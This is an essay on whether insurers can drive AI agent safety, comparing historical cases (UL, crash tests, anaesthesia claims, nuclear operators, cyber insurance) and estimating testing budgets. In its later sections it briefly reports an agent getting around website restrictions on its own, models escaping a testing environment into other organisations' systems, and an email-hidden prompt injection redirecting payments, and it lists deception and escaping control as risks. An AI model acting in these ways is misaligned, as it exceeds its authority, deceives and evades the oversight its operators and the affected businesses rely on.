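UL's mark spread because insurers took it as a sign that a building was insurable, and shops and wholesale buyers began to ask for it. The law didn't require the mark at first. Insurers had also formed the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts the National Electrical Code. The code requires certain products to be certified by an approved laboratory such as UL, and that requirement becomes law where a state or city adopts the code. In most cases, the law still doesn't name UL.

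A recent example is the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects sparking from a damaged wire. UL investigated the device in 1995 and published a standard for it in 1996, and the code began requiring it in 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving an electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

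That is a drop of about 27% over 23 years, and the device explains at most part of it. The code applies mainly to new wiring, so many older homes still lack the device, and appliances improved over the same period. Insurers had stopped funding UL long before 1995, so they didn't pay for this research, though they had created an institution that was still useful a century later.

### Crash tests that carmakers don't pay for

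The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is the clearest case of insurers funding safety work themselves. US car insurers founded it in 1959 and still fund it, so drivers pay for it through their premiums. Trout argues that insurers with about 80% of the market could agree to share the cost far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. Insurers also gain from improvements that a carmaker has little reason to make. If a new headlight stops dazzling oncoming drivers, the car's buyer doesn't benefit, but the oncoming drivers' insurers pay fewer claims.

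The institute crashes cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Buyers look at the ratings, so manufacturers redesign cars that score badly. Once most cars pass, regulators can raise the legal minimum with little resistance, and the institute makes its tests harder. Insurers can support this work without judging how safe a particular customer is, which AI insurers find difficult.

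Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. They attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted. This is plausible, but regulators and carmakers also deserve credit. Federal regulators tightened their rule on roof strength in 2009, the same year the institute began to rate roofs, and carmakers were adding side-curtain airbags throughout the period.

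Trout and colleagues also write that insurers' work on roads contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but most of that fall happened before the institute published its first crash ratings in 1995. Seat belts, better roads, drink-driving laws and faster medical care also contributed.

Car insurers can also influence individual drivers. In one US study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. These drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so the result may not apply to everyone. Another study he cites, from 2004, found strong evidence of moral hazard: the spread of car insurance made drivers less careful.

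### Did claims files make anaesthesia safer?

The price of malpractice insurance for American anaesthesiologists rose steeply in the 1970s. The American Society of Anesthesiologists responded in the mid-1980s with the Closed Claims Project, in which insurers let anaesthesiologists read their files on closed claims to find out what had gone wrong. The society paid for the project, so the insurers' main contribution was data.

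These files were unusually useful because insurers had records of hundreds of deaths from anaesthesia, while a single hospital might go years without one. The files included medical notes, experts' opinions and the amount paid. Many described patients who had stopped getting enough oxygen before anyone noticed. This strengthened the case for two monitors, one that measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger and another that measures carbon dioxide in the breath.

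Doctors who followed the resulting advice earned discounts of 15% to 25%, worth $3,000 to $5,000 a year on a $20,000 premium. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Premiums fell too, even though the average payment on a successful claim rose.

In *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002), the anaesthesiologist Robert Lagasse questioned the tenfold fall. He found that published death rates varied enormously, partly because researchers disagreed about which deaths to blame on anaesthesia. A patient with a weak heart who dies during surgery might count in one study and not in another. Lagasse's own hospital data from the 1990s gave a rate of about 1 in 13,000, hardly better than the 1970s figure.

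The claims files aren't enough to settle the argument, because they don't record how many operations went well. Trout and colleagues point out that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s. But that share would also fall if the number of claims for death and brain damage stayed the same while claims for minor injuries rose. With 56 claims for death or brain damage, for example, an increase in minor-injury claims from 44 to 119 would lower the share from 56% to 32%.

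The insurers' contribution is also hard to separate from other changes. The new monitors came onto the market in the early 1980s, before the project had published much, and hospitals were improving their drugs and training too. The project probably helped doctors see which failures mattered most, and the discounts gave them another reason to act. Anaesthesia almost certainly became safer, but the tenfold figure is a poor measure of the insurers' contribution.

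### Nuclear operators that police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its operator already had liability cover under the Price-Anderson Act from a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers. Trout believes the pool made real efforts to monitor its customers, but concedes sceptics have a point that the accident happened anyway.

The accident also showed operators that they could have to pay for much of the damage to their own plants. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, but the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance. Operators responded by creating two organisations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), funded by their membership dues, inspects and grades plants and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, meaning its customers own it, and insures them against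 damage to their plants.

An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect what the operator pays. The other members also have reason to care about a bad inspection, because they would share the cost of an accident through NEIL and another meltdown could turn the public against all of them. Trout quotes the industry's description of its members as "hostages of each other".

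INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it also needs a regulator to back it up. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's history of the industry in which managers at a company that owned a plant resisted change. INPO got the company's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This worked because the commission could take away the company's licence.

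A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal poor practices at both companies. The two companies settled after other plant owners pressed them to.

Trout writes in his 2026 essay that serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, while each plant produces more energy, and he gives insurers much of the credit. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. Insurers in the 1970s seem to have assumed a rate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which would have meant about ten over that period. However, the government also rewrote its safety rules after 1979, and nobody has separated the effect of those rules from that of INPO and NEIL.

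The 1-in-400 estimate is less impressive than it first appears, because it comes from a 1981 study that calculated it from premiums, not from a figure insurers published. For example, suppose a policy costs $400,000 a year and pays $160 million after a serious accident. If the whole premium goes towards expected claims, the insurer is acting as if the chance of such an accident is 1 in 400 each year.

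But premiums also pay for staff, profit and a margin for uncertainty. If these accounted for half of the $400,000, the implied chance would be 1 in 800. Under this method, an insurer that charged extra because it did not know the risk would look the same as one that correctly judged the risk to be high. The study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so insurers would have had the benefit of hindsight in setting any premiums after the accident.

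Even so, 1 in 800 would be much closer to the early record than the official estimate of 1 in 20,000. The insurers benefited from their caution, whether or not they based it on good analysis.

### Do insurers gain when losses fall?

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) use examples like these in *Outsourcing Regulation* to argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments. Regulators need information to decide what counts as safe, check whether people comply and set the right penalty. Insurers already collect much of this information to set prices and settle claims. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that regulators aren't paid for performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

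One of their examples is housing. Most buyers can't tell whether a house would survive a storm or an earthquake, and the federal government sets few rules on how to build one. Insurers help fill this gap by rating towns' building codes and pressing local governments to enforce stricter ones. Ben-Shahar and Logue think that where insurers do such work well, the law can be reduced to a simple rule about who pays.

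The main reply came in 2022 from Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who is one of the two critics of AI insurance quoted earlier. They accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but think most of these efforts only offset a problem that insurance itself creates. For example, the retailer would have bought its $5,000 test anyway if it had no insurance, so an insurer that requires the test only restores the testing that its policy discouraged.

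To do better than that, insurers must want losses to fall below the level they would reach without insurance. Competition weakens this motive. Suppose insurers pay $100 million a year in claims and charge $125 million, which leaves $25 million for expenses and profit. If they jointly fund research that halves claims, they have $75 million left until the policies come up for renewal. Competition then pushes premiums down towards $62.5 million, which leaves only $12.5 million.

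The usual answer is that cheaper cover attracts new customers. If the price halves and twice as many businesses buy cover, insurers collect the same total premiums as before, and each policy carries less risk. This may well happen with AI agents, because few businesses have cover that explicitly includes AI losses. It is less likely in a market where nearly everyone is already insured.

*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) goes further, arguing that insurers can profit from working together to increase risk, because more danger means more demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute this, and the record of the IIHS is evidence against it as a general rule. The weaker claim that insurers often don't care enough to reduce risk has better support.

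Trout himself lists several failures that don't appear among the four models. Insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused on teaching them to avoid lawsuits, which is cheaper than improving a workplace. Insurers can also be sued over the safety advice they give. An AI insurer that tested an agent carelessly might be sued too, and that risk would give it a reason not to test at all.

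Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers regulate their customers, including pricing, loss prevention services, research and education, and work with public regulators. The best results in the four cases came mostly from research, with help from regulators. Discounts for individual customers helped somewhat in anaesthesia and nuclear power, but they played little part in the success of UL or the IIHS. AIUC's flywheel depends much more on such discounts.

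### Which conditions hold for AI agents?

The four industries had several advantages in common, though not all to the same degree. AI agents have some of them.

| Condition | Electricity | Roads | Anaesthesia | Nuclear power | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer knows which losses it must pay | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Often unclear |
| Safety lessons stay useful for years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only some |
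| People can count the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they dispute the causes | Only near misses, as meltdowns are rare | Only if someone notices it |
| Companies share data on failures | Yes, through UL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| A group shares the cost | Insurers, then manufacturers | Insurers | The doctors' society | Operators | No comparable body |

Insurers don't need clear liability rules to cover a customer's own losses. Fire insurers and NEIL pay for their customers' damage whoever is at fault, and insurance for a deleted database could work the same way. When an agent harms someone else, though, the insurer has to know who will be liable. Clear liability can also lead insurers to pay for safety work. After American states began making employers pay for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates halved between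 1926 and 1945, although better machinery also contributed. Liability for AI is unsettled and the wording of many policies is still in dispute, so insurers may benefit more from spending on lawyers than on safety engineers.

The speed at which AI agents change is a more serious problem. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing an agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with ten years for a car and fifty for a nuclear plant. They see this as an advantage because insurers could learn faster. But the arc-fault device took four years to get from UL's investigation to the electrical code. AI agents would go through six cycles in that time, and a standard written during the first might be useless by the last. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, which keeps it current but leaves little time to find out whether a requirement works. Simple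 limits, such as a cap on the size of a refund, are the most likely to last.

AI agents are easier to test for failures than nuclear reactors, because a tester can run an agent thousands of times at little cost. But testers lack a reliable count of failures in actual use. The Closed Claims Project had a similar weakness and still helped doctors find common causes of harm.

US law already lets insurers pool their claims data, so the lack of a shared database is largely their own choice. Insurers keep their records private in the hope of setting better prices than their competitors, a habit that also held back cyber insurance. The Closed Claims Project suggests a way around this, since insurers only had to open their old files to a professional society, which did the rest of the work. AI developers have no equivalent society, but a university or a government institute could do the same.

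The IIHS may be the easiest model to copy. Insurers could jointly pay a laboratory to test the most widely used agents and publish the scores, as they do for cars. The laboratory wouldn't need fees from developers, and the scores could also help businesses that never buy AI insurance. But like other benchmark scores, they would be a weaker guide to risk than car ratings are, because cars of the same model are nearly identical when they leave the factory, while the danger from a coding agent depends on what its owner lets it access.

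## Why has cyber insurance done less for security?

Two companies running the same software can face very different risks if only one has set it up carefully. Cyber insurers have dealt with this problem for more than 20 years, so their business is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents. It is also the sceptics' main evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance helps companies pay for attacks and avoid liability but does little to prevent attacks, and they expect the same of AI insurance.

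### What officials hoped for in 2012

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. People who learned of a theft could sue, and insurers began to cover the legal bills. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, cited by Schwarcz and Wolff, found that the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal fees, $990,000 to detect and investigate, and $170,000 to notify people.

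In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would improve computer security the way they had improved fire safety, where building owners install sprinklers to get cover. Insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then require them or reward them with discounts. They could also update their requirements every year, while a new regulation might take several years. AIUC's flywheel relies on much the same reasoning.

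The cyber insurance market grew, and insurers extended their cover to ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. But according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers never worked out a set of best practices to reward with discounts. CSIS similarly writes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers said about their security.

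Trout and colleagues report that some insurers do reward good security, with the discounts of up to 25% mentioned earlier. This is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's claim, which is about most insurers.

### A form instead of an inspection

A large company's network contains many kinds of hardware and software, and finding its weak points takes skilled testers. Most insurers instead use a questionnaire to ask whether the company encrypts its data, installs updates regularly and uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A company can answer yes about MFA and still have forgotten to switch it on for a few old accounts, any one of which could be enough for an attacker to get in.

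Because the answers reveal so little, most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spends $100,000 on security may therefore pay the same premium as a similar company that spends nothing.

An insurer that assessed clients more strictly would learn more about their security but might lose business. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers know of more accurate methods than their questionnaires but have kept the questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. Trout adds that insurers entering a new market may deliberately charge too little, to win customers and collect claims data faster than their rivals. Trout and colleagues think such price competition delayed the spread of multi-factor authentication (MFA). In their view, reinsurers could have stopped it by demanding minimum security standards from every insurer they backed.

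Small policies get the least scrutiny, because an inspection costs about the same whether the policy limit is $1 million or $100 million. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention from insurers. The largest specialist AI policies, at $50 million, are below that level, although AIUC does test its customers' agents.

The weakness of this approach became obvious in 2019 and 2020, when a sharp rise in ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers had little data because companies didn't have to report most attacks, and the data soon went out of date because criminals kept changing their methods. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* argues that cyber insurers have repeatedly set the wrong prices because they generally have little idea what leads to serious incidents.

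Trout, in his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, points out that cyber insurance is profitable overall, so insurers must be pricing the total risk fairly well. Both sides may be right, because an insurer that raises everyone's premium after a bad year can cover its claims without knowing which customers were careless.

### Findings that lawyers keep quiet

When a company with cyber insurance discovers a break-in, it can call its insurer's hotline. The insurer puts it in touch with a lawyer known as a breach coach, who hires the forensic investigators. It matters who hires them because US courts usually can't force a company to hand over confidential communications made to get legal advice. If the lawyer hired the investigators, the company can argue that their findings are part of that advice and that it doesn't have to share them with customers who sue.

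From a lawyer's point of view, it is safest not to have a written report of a cyberattack. Schwarcz and Wolff say that the lawyers provided by insurers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. As a result, an insurer can pay thousands of claims and still not know whether multi-factor authentication would have prevented them. Trout concedes this point and adds that some lawyers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked, which may then fail to fix the vulnerability the attackers used.

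AI insurers could easily repeat this mistake. Trout and colleagues recommend copying much of the breach-coach system for AI failures, with specialists who can shut down or repair a faulty agent. They also want insurers to require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, to help them learn from failures. But a company facing a lawsuit would have good reason to resist writing one, unless the law protected the report or required every company to produce it.

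Both sides therefore want governments to require more disclosure. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff think this could have happened 20 years earlier if officials hadn't expected insurers to collect the data. Major insurers did start pooling their data in 2021, through a company called CyberAcuView, but ransomware had already surged.

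### Paying the attacker

Cyber insurance can also encourage the criminals who cause the losses, an effect economists call third-party moral hazard. Suppose a gang locks a company's files and demands $500,000, and restoring them from backups would cost $800,000. If the company has no insurance and only $200,000 in cash, the gang may have to settle for that. If the company has a $1 million policy, it can pay the full $500,000, and its insurer will prefer that to an $800,000 repair bill. The gang then has an extra $300,000 to spend on attacking other companies, most of which have a different insurer or none.

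Nobody seems to know how large this effect is. The closest comparison is kidnap insurance, and Trout calls the evidence that banning it reduced kidnappings anecdotal. He also notes that kidnap insurers have worked hard to limit the problem, which scholars think they could do because there are few of them. An insurer with most of the market will probably face the next kidnapper too, so it gains by keeping ransoms low, while a cyber insurer with 5% of the market gains much less from doing so.

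Better security can also move crime instead of preventing it. If one company installs MFA, a gang may attack another that hasn't. The first company's insurer saves money, but total losses may not change.

### How much of the damage do insurers pay for?

Trout and colleagues put global cyber premiums at about $16 billion a year, roughly half of which insurers pass on to reinsurers. They cite estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. If insurers pay out half of their premiums in claims, or $8 billion, total losses would be $80 billion to $800 billion a year. But Trout and colleagues also put total losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, which would make the insured share less than 0.1%. These estimates of total losses are clearly very rough, but under all of them most losses are uninsured.

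Even the size of the cyber insurance market is uncertain. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, put the US market alone at $16.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with $16 billion for the whole world. They call cyber insurance a thriving business and expect AI insurance to develop in a similar way. Abraham also co-wrote the 2022 critique of insurers as regulators. The two views are compatible because a market can grow without making its customers safer.

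Businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. If a breach caused $1 million in losses, the insurer would pay $280,000, or $140,000 if a reinsurer covered half. Preventing the breach would then save the insurer 14 cents per dollar of damage, which helps explain why insurers spend so little on prevention. The customer would still bear $720,000, so it would keep most of its incentive to be careful.

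### Safer companies or choosier insurers?

Some evidence suggests that cyber insurers have done better since the ransomware surge. But an insurer's results can improve either because its customers become safer or because it stops covering the riskiest ones.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies. Fifty use multi-factor authentication (MFA) and lose an average of $10,000 a year each to attacks, while the other fifty don't and lose an average of $50,000 each. Total losses are $3 million. If the insurer drops the fifty companies without MFA, its customers' average loss falls from $30,000 to $10,000, but nobody is safer and total losses are still $3 million. Now suppose 25 of those fifty install MFA to keep their cover, which cuts their average loss to $10,000, and the insurer drops the other 25. Total losses fall to $2 million. The average loss among the insurer's customers is $10,000 in both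 cases, so the insurer can't tell from that average whether any company became safer.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is the strongest example of insurers improving security. Many insurers made it a condition of cover after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021, and it is cheap enough that some companies must have installed it to keep their policies. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making MFA standard, but gives no evidence. Others were asking for it too, including New York's financial regulator, which had required many firms to use MFA for remote access since 2018. Insurers probably sped up its spread, but nobody has measured by how much.

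A second piece of evidence is the gap between good and bad insurers. Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The best quarter of insurers had loss ratios 29% below the market's on average. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, and that careful selection, required safeguards and advice to customers must also have helped.

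This is reasonable, but each quarter contains only five insurance groups, so a few very large claims could change the average a lot. Some insurers will do better in any year by luck, so the evidence would be more convincing if the same ones did better every year. Prices also affect loss ratios. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $60 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60%. If it raises its prices by half and keeps the same customers and claims, the ratio falls to 40% with no change in security.

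Trout and colleagues find some support in specialist insurers such as Beazley and Corvus, which help customers with security and report low loss ratios. But they also cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that cyber insurers could cut their loss ratios by 16% by selecting customers better. Choosing safer customers therefore likely explains at least part of the specialists' low loss ratios.

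The third piece of evidence is a survey of German businesses, which Trout and colleagues credit to a report by the insurer Allianz. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by about 250% across the economy as a whole.

Better security could explain this difference, but so could insurers turning away weak applicants after 2020, or criminals moving to easier, uninsured targets. If the survey counted only losses that insurers paid, higher deductibles and new exclusions would also have kept the increase down. A fairer test would follow the same companies before and after they bought insurance, and compare them with similar companies that could have bought it but didn't. Allianz has some of the data needed for this test, but it also sells cyber insurance and so has a financial interest in the result.

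### Are agent failures more like accidents or crimes?

Trout accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's history but thinks cyber insurers have begun to fix their mistakes. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, so they can spot a newly exposed server before the next annual questionnaire. Insurers also broadly agree on a few basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication.

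He also argues that crude pricing is better than none. A premium that rises with a company's size makes the company pay more as it takes on more risk, which discourages reckless growth. This argument is weak when applied to AI agents if insurers measure size by revenue, since a company could run ten times as many agents without increasing its revenue.

The most important disagreement is about what made cyber insurance difficult. Trout blames both fast-changing technology and intelligent attackers, and expects AI insurers to face fewer attackers. Trout also finds that insurers have much more trouble reducing crime than accidents. If a retailer's agent misreads the returns policy by accident, it won't do so more often because the retailer is insured, and fixing it won't make another retailer's agent fail.

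Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many AI failures are accidents, which could in theory make them easier to predict. But they think AI changes too fast for past losses to be a useful guide, except in narrow uses with a long record. They add that cyber insurers could at least build expertise in a single product, whereas AI losses are spread across many kinds of policy. Trout answers that insurers don't have to wait for losses, because they can test an agent cheaply before it fails.

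For common accidents, Trout has the better argument. An insurer can repeat a refund test whenever the retailer changes its model, but no test can show what criminals will invent next year. Insurers also dealt with faulty software in the 1990s, when many older programs stored years as two digits and could have failed in 2000. Insurers excluded those losses and pressed customers to repair their systems. That was an unusually easy case, though, because everyone knew what the fault was and when it could cause failures.

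Insurance doesn't always reduce accidental harm. In the pollution studies that Trout reviews, it seems to have reduced disasters such as oil spills, but it did little to reduce small, frequent pollution and sometimes made companies less careful. Most agent failures so far have been small, so even when they are accidents, these studies give limited reason to expect insurance to reduce them.

Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that insurers can't reward good AI security while experts disagree about what it is. But one of the surveys they cite is evidence against this. IBM found in 2025 that 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those companies had no access controls on their AI systems. An insurer could require such basic controls without a complete theory of AI safety. The survey would be stronger evidence, though, if it showed how many of the other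 87% had access controls.

Many agent failures will also be crimes. A thief who hides an instruction in an email so that an agent sends money to the wrong account will change the wording when it stops working. Insurers would face the same problem as they do with ransomware, where attackers keep changing their methods. The limits on payments described earlier should help most against these attacks.

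The hardest failures to classify are those where an agent gets around a restriction by itself, as Claude did on several real websites in 2026. Nobody is trying to commit a crime, and insurance doesn't encourage the agent, but blocking one route may only lead it to find another. Trout allows for this by limiting his optimism to AI systems that "aren't scheming against their creators". But an agent can cause this problem without scheming, just by being good at finishing its task, and developers are working hard to make agents better at that.

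## How much testing does the AI insurance market pay for, and of what kind?

AI insurers collect far less in premiums than cyber insurers, so they have less to spend on preventing losses. By a rough estimate from public figures, their market pays for about $8 million of testing and related safety work in 2026 and could pay for about $350 million a year in the early 2030s. Vendors would probably buy much of this work without insurance, and nearly all of it is meant to find ordinary product faults.

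### The public figures

US regulators make insurers report their cyber premiums separately, and Trout and colleagues want the same for AI cover. Until then, forecasts are the main guide to premiums. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers and has recommended AIUC, cites an estimate that insurers could write $4.7 billion of AI liability premiums a year by 2032. It doesn't name the forecaster, but the consultancy Deloitte published the same figure in 2024, assuming growth of about 80% a year. At that rate, premiums in 2026 would be about $140 million, but this is only calculated back from a forecast, and actual premiums could be several times higher or lower.

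The number of certified companies is also uncertain. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, earned an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its agents in August and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. CPA Practice Advisor adds Fieldguide and BlackLine, and Why You Should Join adds Ada, which makes customer-service agents. Together these sources name eight holders, including KPMG, which also mentions others without naming them. More may follow, since the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification in October.

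Kvist has said only that an AIUC-1 certificate costs a five- or six-figure sum, but the prices of similar audits narrow the range. Why You Should Join puts a SOC 2 audit, which checks how a software company protects its customers' data, at $20,000 to $60,000. For a first ISO 42001 certificate, Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* gives several thousand dollars to more than $75,000. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* gives $15,000 to $60,000 for small and mid-sized companies and $80,000 to $200,000 or more for large ones. Vanta and CertPro sell help with certification, so they should know the prices, but they also have a reason to make them look affordable. An estimate of $50,000 for AIUC-1 seems reasonable.

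AIUC has little money of its own to add for testing. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* lists no funding beyond a $15 million seed round, which also has to pay for staff and sales.

The share of premiums that insurers spend on loss control is the hardest figure to find, because they seldom publish it. American drivers, for example, pay more than $300 billion a year in car insurance premiums, and the crash-testing institute that their insurers jointly fund has a budget in the tens of millions, or roughly 0.01% of premiums. Individual insurers also spend on inspections and advice, so the full share is higher. The estimate below uses 2%, which is a guess.

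### A small case and a large one

The estimate adds what insurers spend to what certified companies spend:

testing money = (premiums × share spent on loss control) + (certified companies × cost of a certificate)

| | Small case, 2026 | Large case, early 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $140 million (worked back from the forecast) | $5 billion (the forecast, rounded up) |
| Share spent on loss control | 2% (assumed) | 2% (assumed) |
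| Insurers' spending | $2.8 million | $100 million |
| Certified companies | 100 (assumed) | 5,000 (assumed) |
| Cost of a certificate | $50,000 (assumed) | $50,000 (assumed) |
| Certified companies' spending | $5 million | $250 million |
| Total per year | $7.8 million | $350 million |

Five thousand certificates is a small number compared with the likely number of SOC 2 audits. The market for those audits was worth $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the same newsletter. At $20,000 to $60,000 each, that would be 70,000 to 210,000 audits a year.

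The total in the large case depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to $200 million if a certificate costs $20,000, and rises to $750 million if insurers spend 10% of premiums on loss control, as they might if they tested every customer themselves.

Both totals include work that isn't testing. CertPro puts the certification body's fees for ISO 42001 at $5,000 to $25,000, so most of the cost can go to consultants, documents and internal audits. AIUC-1 involves more technical testing, but its price also covers an audit of company policies. If half of the $50,000 pays for technical tests, certified companies in the large case spend $125 million on them rather than $250 million.

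However, the formula leaves out the vendor's own work. If two engineers, each costing $5,000 a week, spend six weeks fixing the problems the tests find, the repairs cost $60,000, more than the certificate.

### How does that compare with other safety spending?

The small case is tiny even by the standards of AI safety, which has never had much money. The US Congress gave the government's new AI safety institute up to $10 million in 2024. The British government put an initial £100 million (about $125 million) into its equivalent in 2023. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single grant round.

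The large case is twice the sum of those three figures, but it describes a market several years away, and other budgets will have changed by then. That market would also pay for different work, because a vendor that buys a certificate mostly wants to know whether its agent gives wrong answers, while a foundation can fund a study of whether models hide their intentions.

AI developers probably spend far more on safety than insurers will for years. A developer with 200 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing power, would spend $200 million a year, and three such developers would spend $600 million. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, insurance seems more likely to matter for companies that build on a model than for those that train one.

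### Would vendors buy the tests anyway?

In the large case, certificates account for $250 million of the $350 million. They also depend least on insurance, because a certificate helps a vendor win customers whether or not the vendor buys a policy.

Companies involved with AIUC-1 openly promote certification as a way to win customers. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that certified companies get a badge for their website or "sales collateral". The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, where customers compare vendors' security. Zeltser, who has no stake in AIUC's sales, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified would be that buyers ask for it. Ada used its certificate to get its agent approved by one of the world's largest social media platforms,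 according to Why You Should Join. The newsletter also cites a survey in which 72% of vendors had undergone a compliance audit to win a client.

KPMG's certificate may have had little to do with insurance. KPMG's announcement describes the tests, the standard and the firm's reputation for trust, but doesn't mention buying a policy. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, and a KPMG executive told CFO Dive that they found no critical or major vulnerabilities. KPMG was already using the agent, which interviews staff about their expertise, so the tests probably didn't change its decision to deploy it, though bad results could have.

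The same executive, Aisha Tahirkheli, said that not every agent needs a certificate and that the amount of testing should depend on an agent's authority, its access and the harm it could do. That is good advice, but certificates aren't sold that way. A vendor gains most by certifying the agent its customers ask about, which may not be its most dangerous one.

Some of the work also overlaps with earlier audits. A company with an ISO 42001 certificate can reuse many of its controls for AIUC-1, particularly in governance and data security, according to Sensiba, which audits companies against both standards. The technical tests of the agent are the part most likely to be new.

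Insurance may improve the quality of testing more than it increases the quantity. By some estimates, Britain has more than 500 firms selling AI assurance, and Trout and colleagues point out that few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body. If the prospect of paying claims makes testers more thorough, insurance improves testing even when the vendor would have bought a weaker test without it.

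If insurance is the reason for one certificate in five and for half of insurers' own spending on loss control, the additional money is $100 million a year in the large case and $2.4 million in the small one. AIUC could improve on this guess by publishing how many certified companies also hold a policy. If nine in ten don't, insurance is probably not the reason for most of the testing.

### Product faults and severe risks

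The tests KPMG lists covered invented answers, conversations on high-risk subjects, unsafe content and prompt injection. All of these can embarrass a business or cost it money soon after it deploys an agent. The severe risks differ mainly because their losses fall on other people or on nobody in particular.

| What could go wrong | Who bears the loss | Who has a reason to pay for a test |
|---|---|---|
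| The agent invents an answer | The business and its customer | The vendor, which could lose the contract |
| The agent leaks data | The business and the people whose data it holds | The vendor and the business, which could face lawsuits |
| The agent takes an unauthorised action | Usually the business | The business and its insurer |
| The agent deceives people about what it is doing | Anyone who relies on its account | The business, but only if it suspects a problem |
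| The agent escapes human control | Mostly outsiders | The model's developer, up to what it could lose |
| The agent helps someone make a mass-casualty weapon | The public | The model's developer and governments |
| Many agents fail by interacting with each other | Many businesses at once | No single company |

A retailer that loses $100,000 to wrong refunds has an obvious reason to want a test for them, and it can check whether the test worked by seeing whether wrong refunds become rarer. It can't use this method to check a test for whether its refund agent could help cause a pandemic, because it will never see a drop in the number of pandemics the agent helps to cause.

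The boundary between the two groups isn't always clear. For example, AIUC-1's safety requirements mention deceptive responses, but it is much easier to design a test for a chatbot that misleads customers about a price than for a model that hides its aims from its developers. Testing whether a refund agent exceeds its authority also gives some evidence about control, but only within the retailer's own systems.

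Some severe failures also happen before an insurer has a customer to test. According to CFO Dive, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped a testing environment and gained access to other organisations' systems. Neither a certificate for a vendor's agent nor the accompanying insurance covers what the model's developer does in its own laboratory.

### Why no single insurer pays for the research

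Running a known test on one agent mostly benefits that agent's owner and insurer, whereas inventing a test for deception benefits everyone who uses AI, including competitors that paid nothing. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) applies this point to AI safety research generally. Economists would call a safety idea a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to use without others learning it. Markets usually produce too little of such goods.

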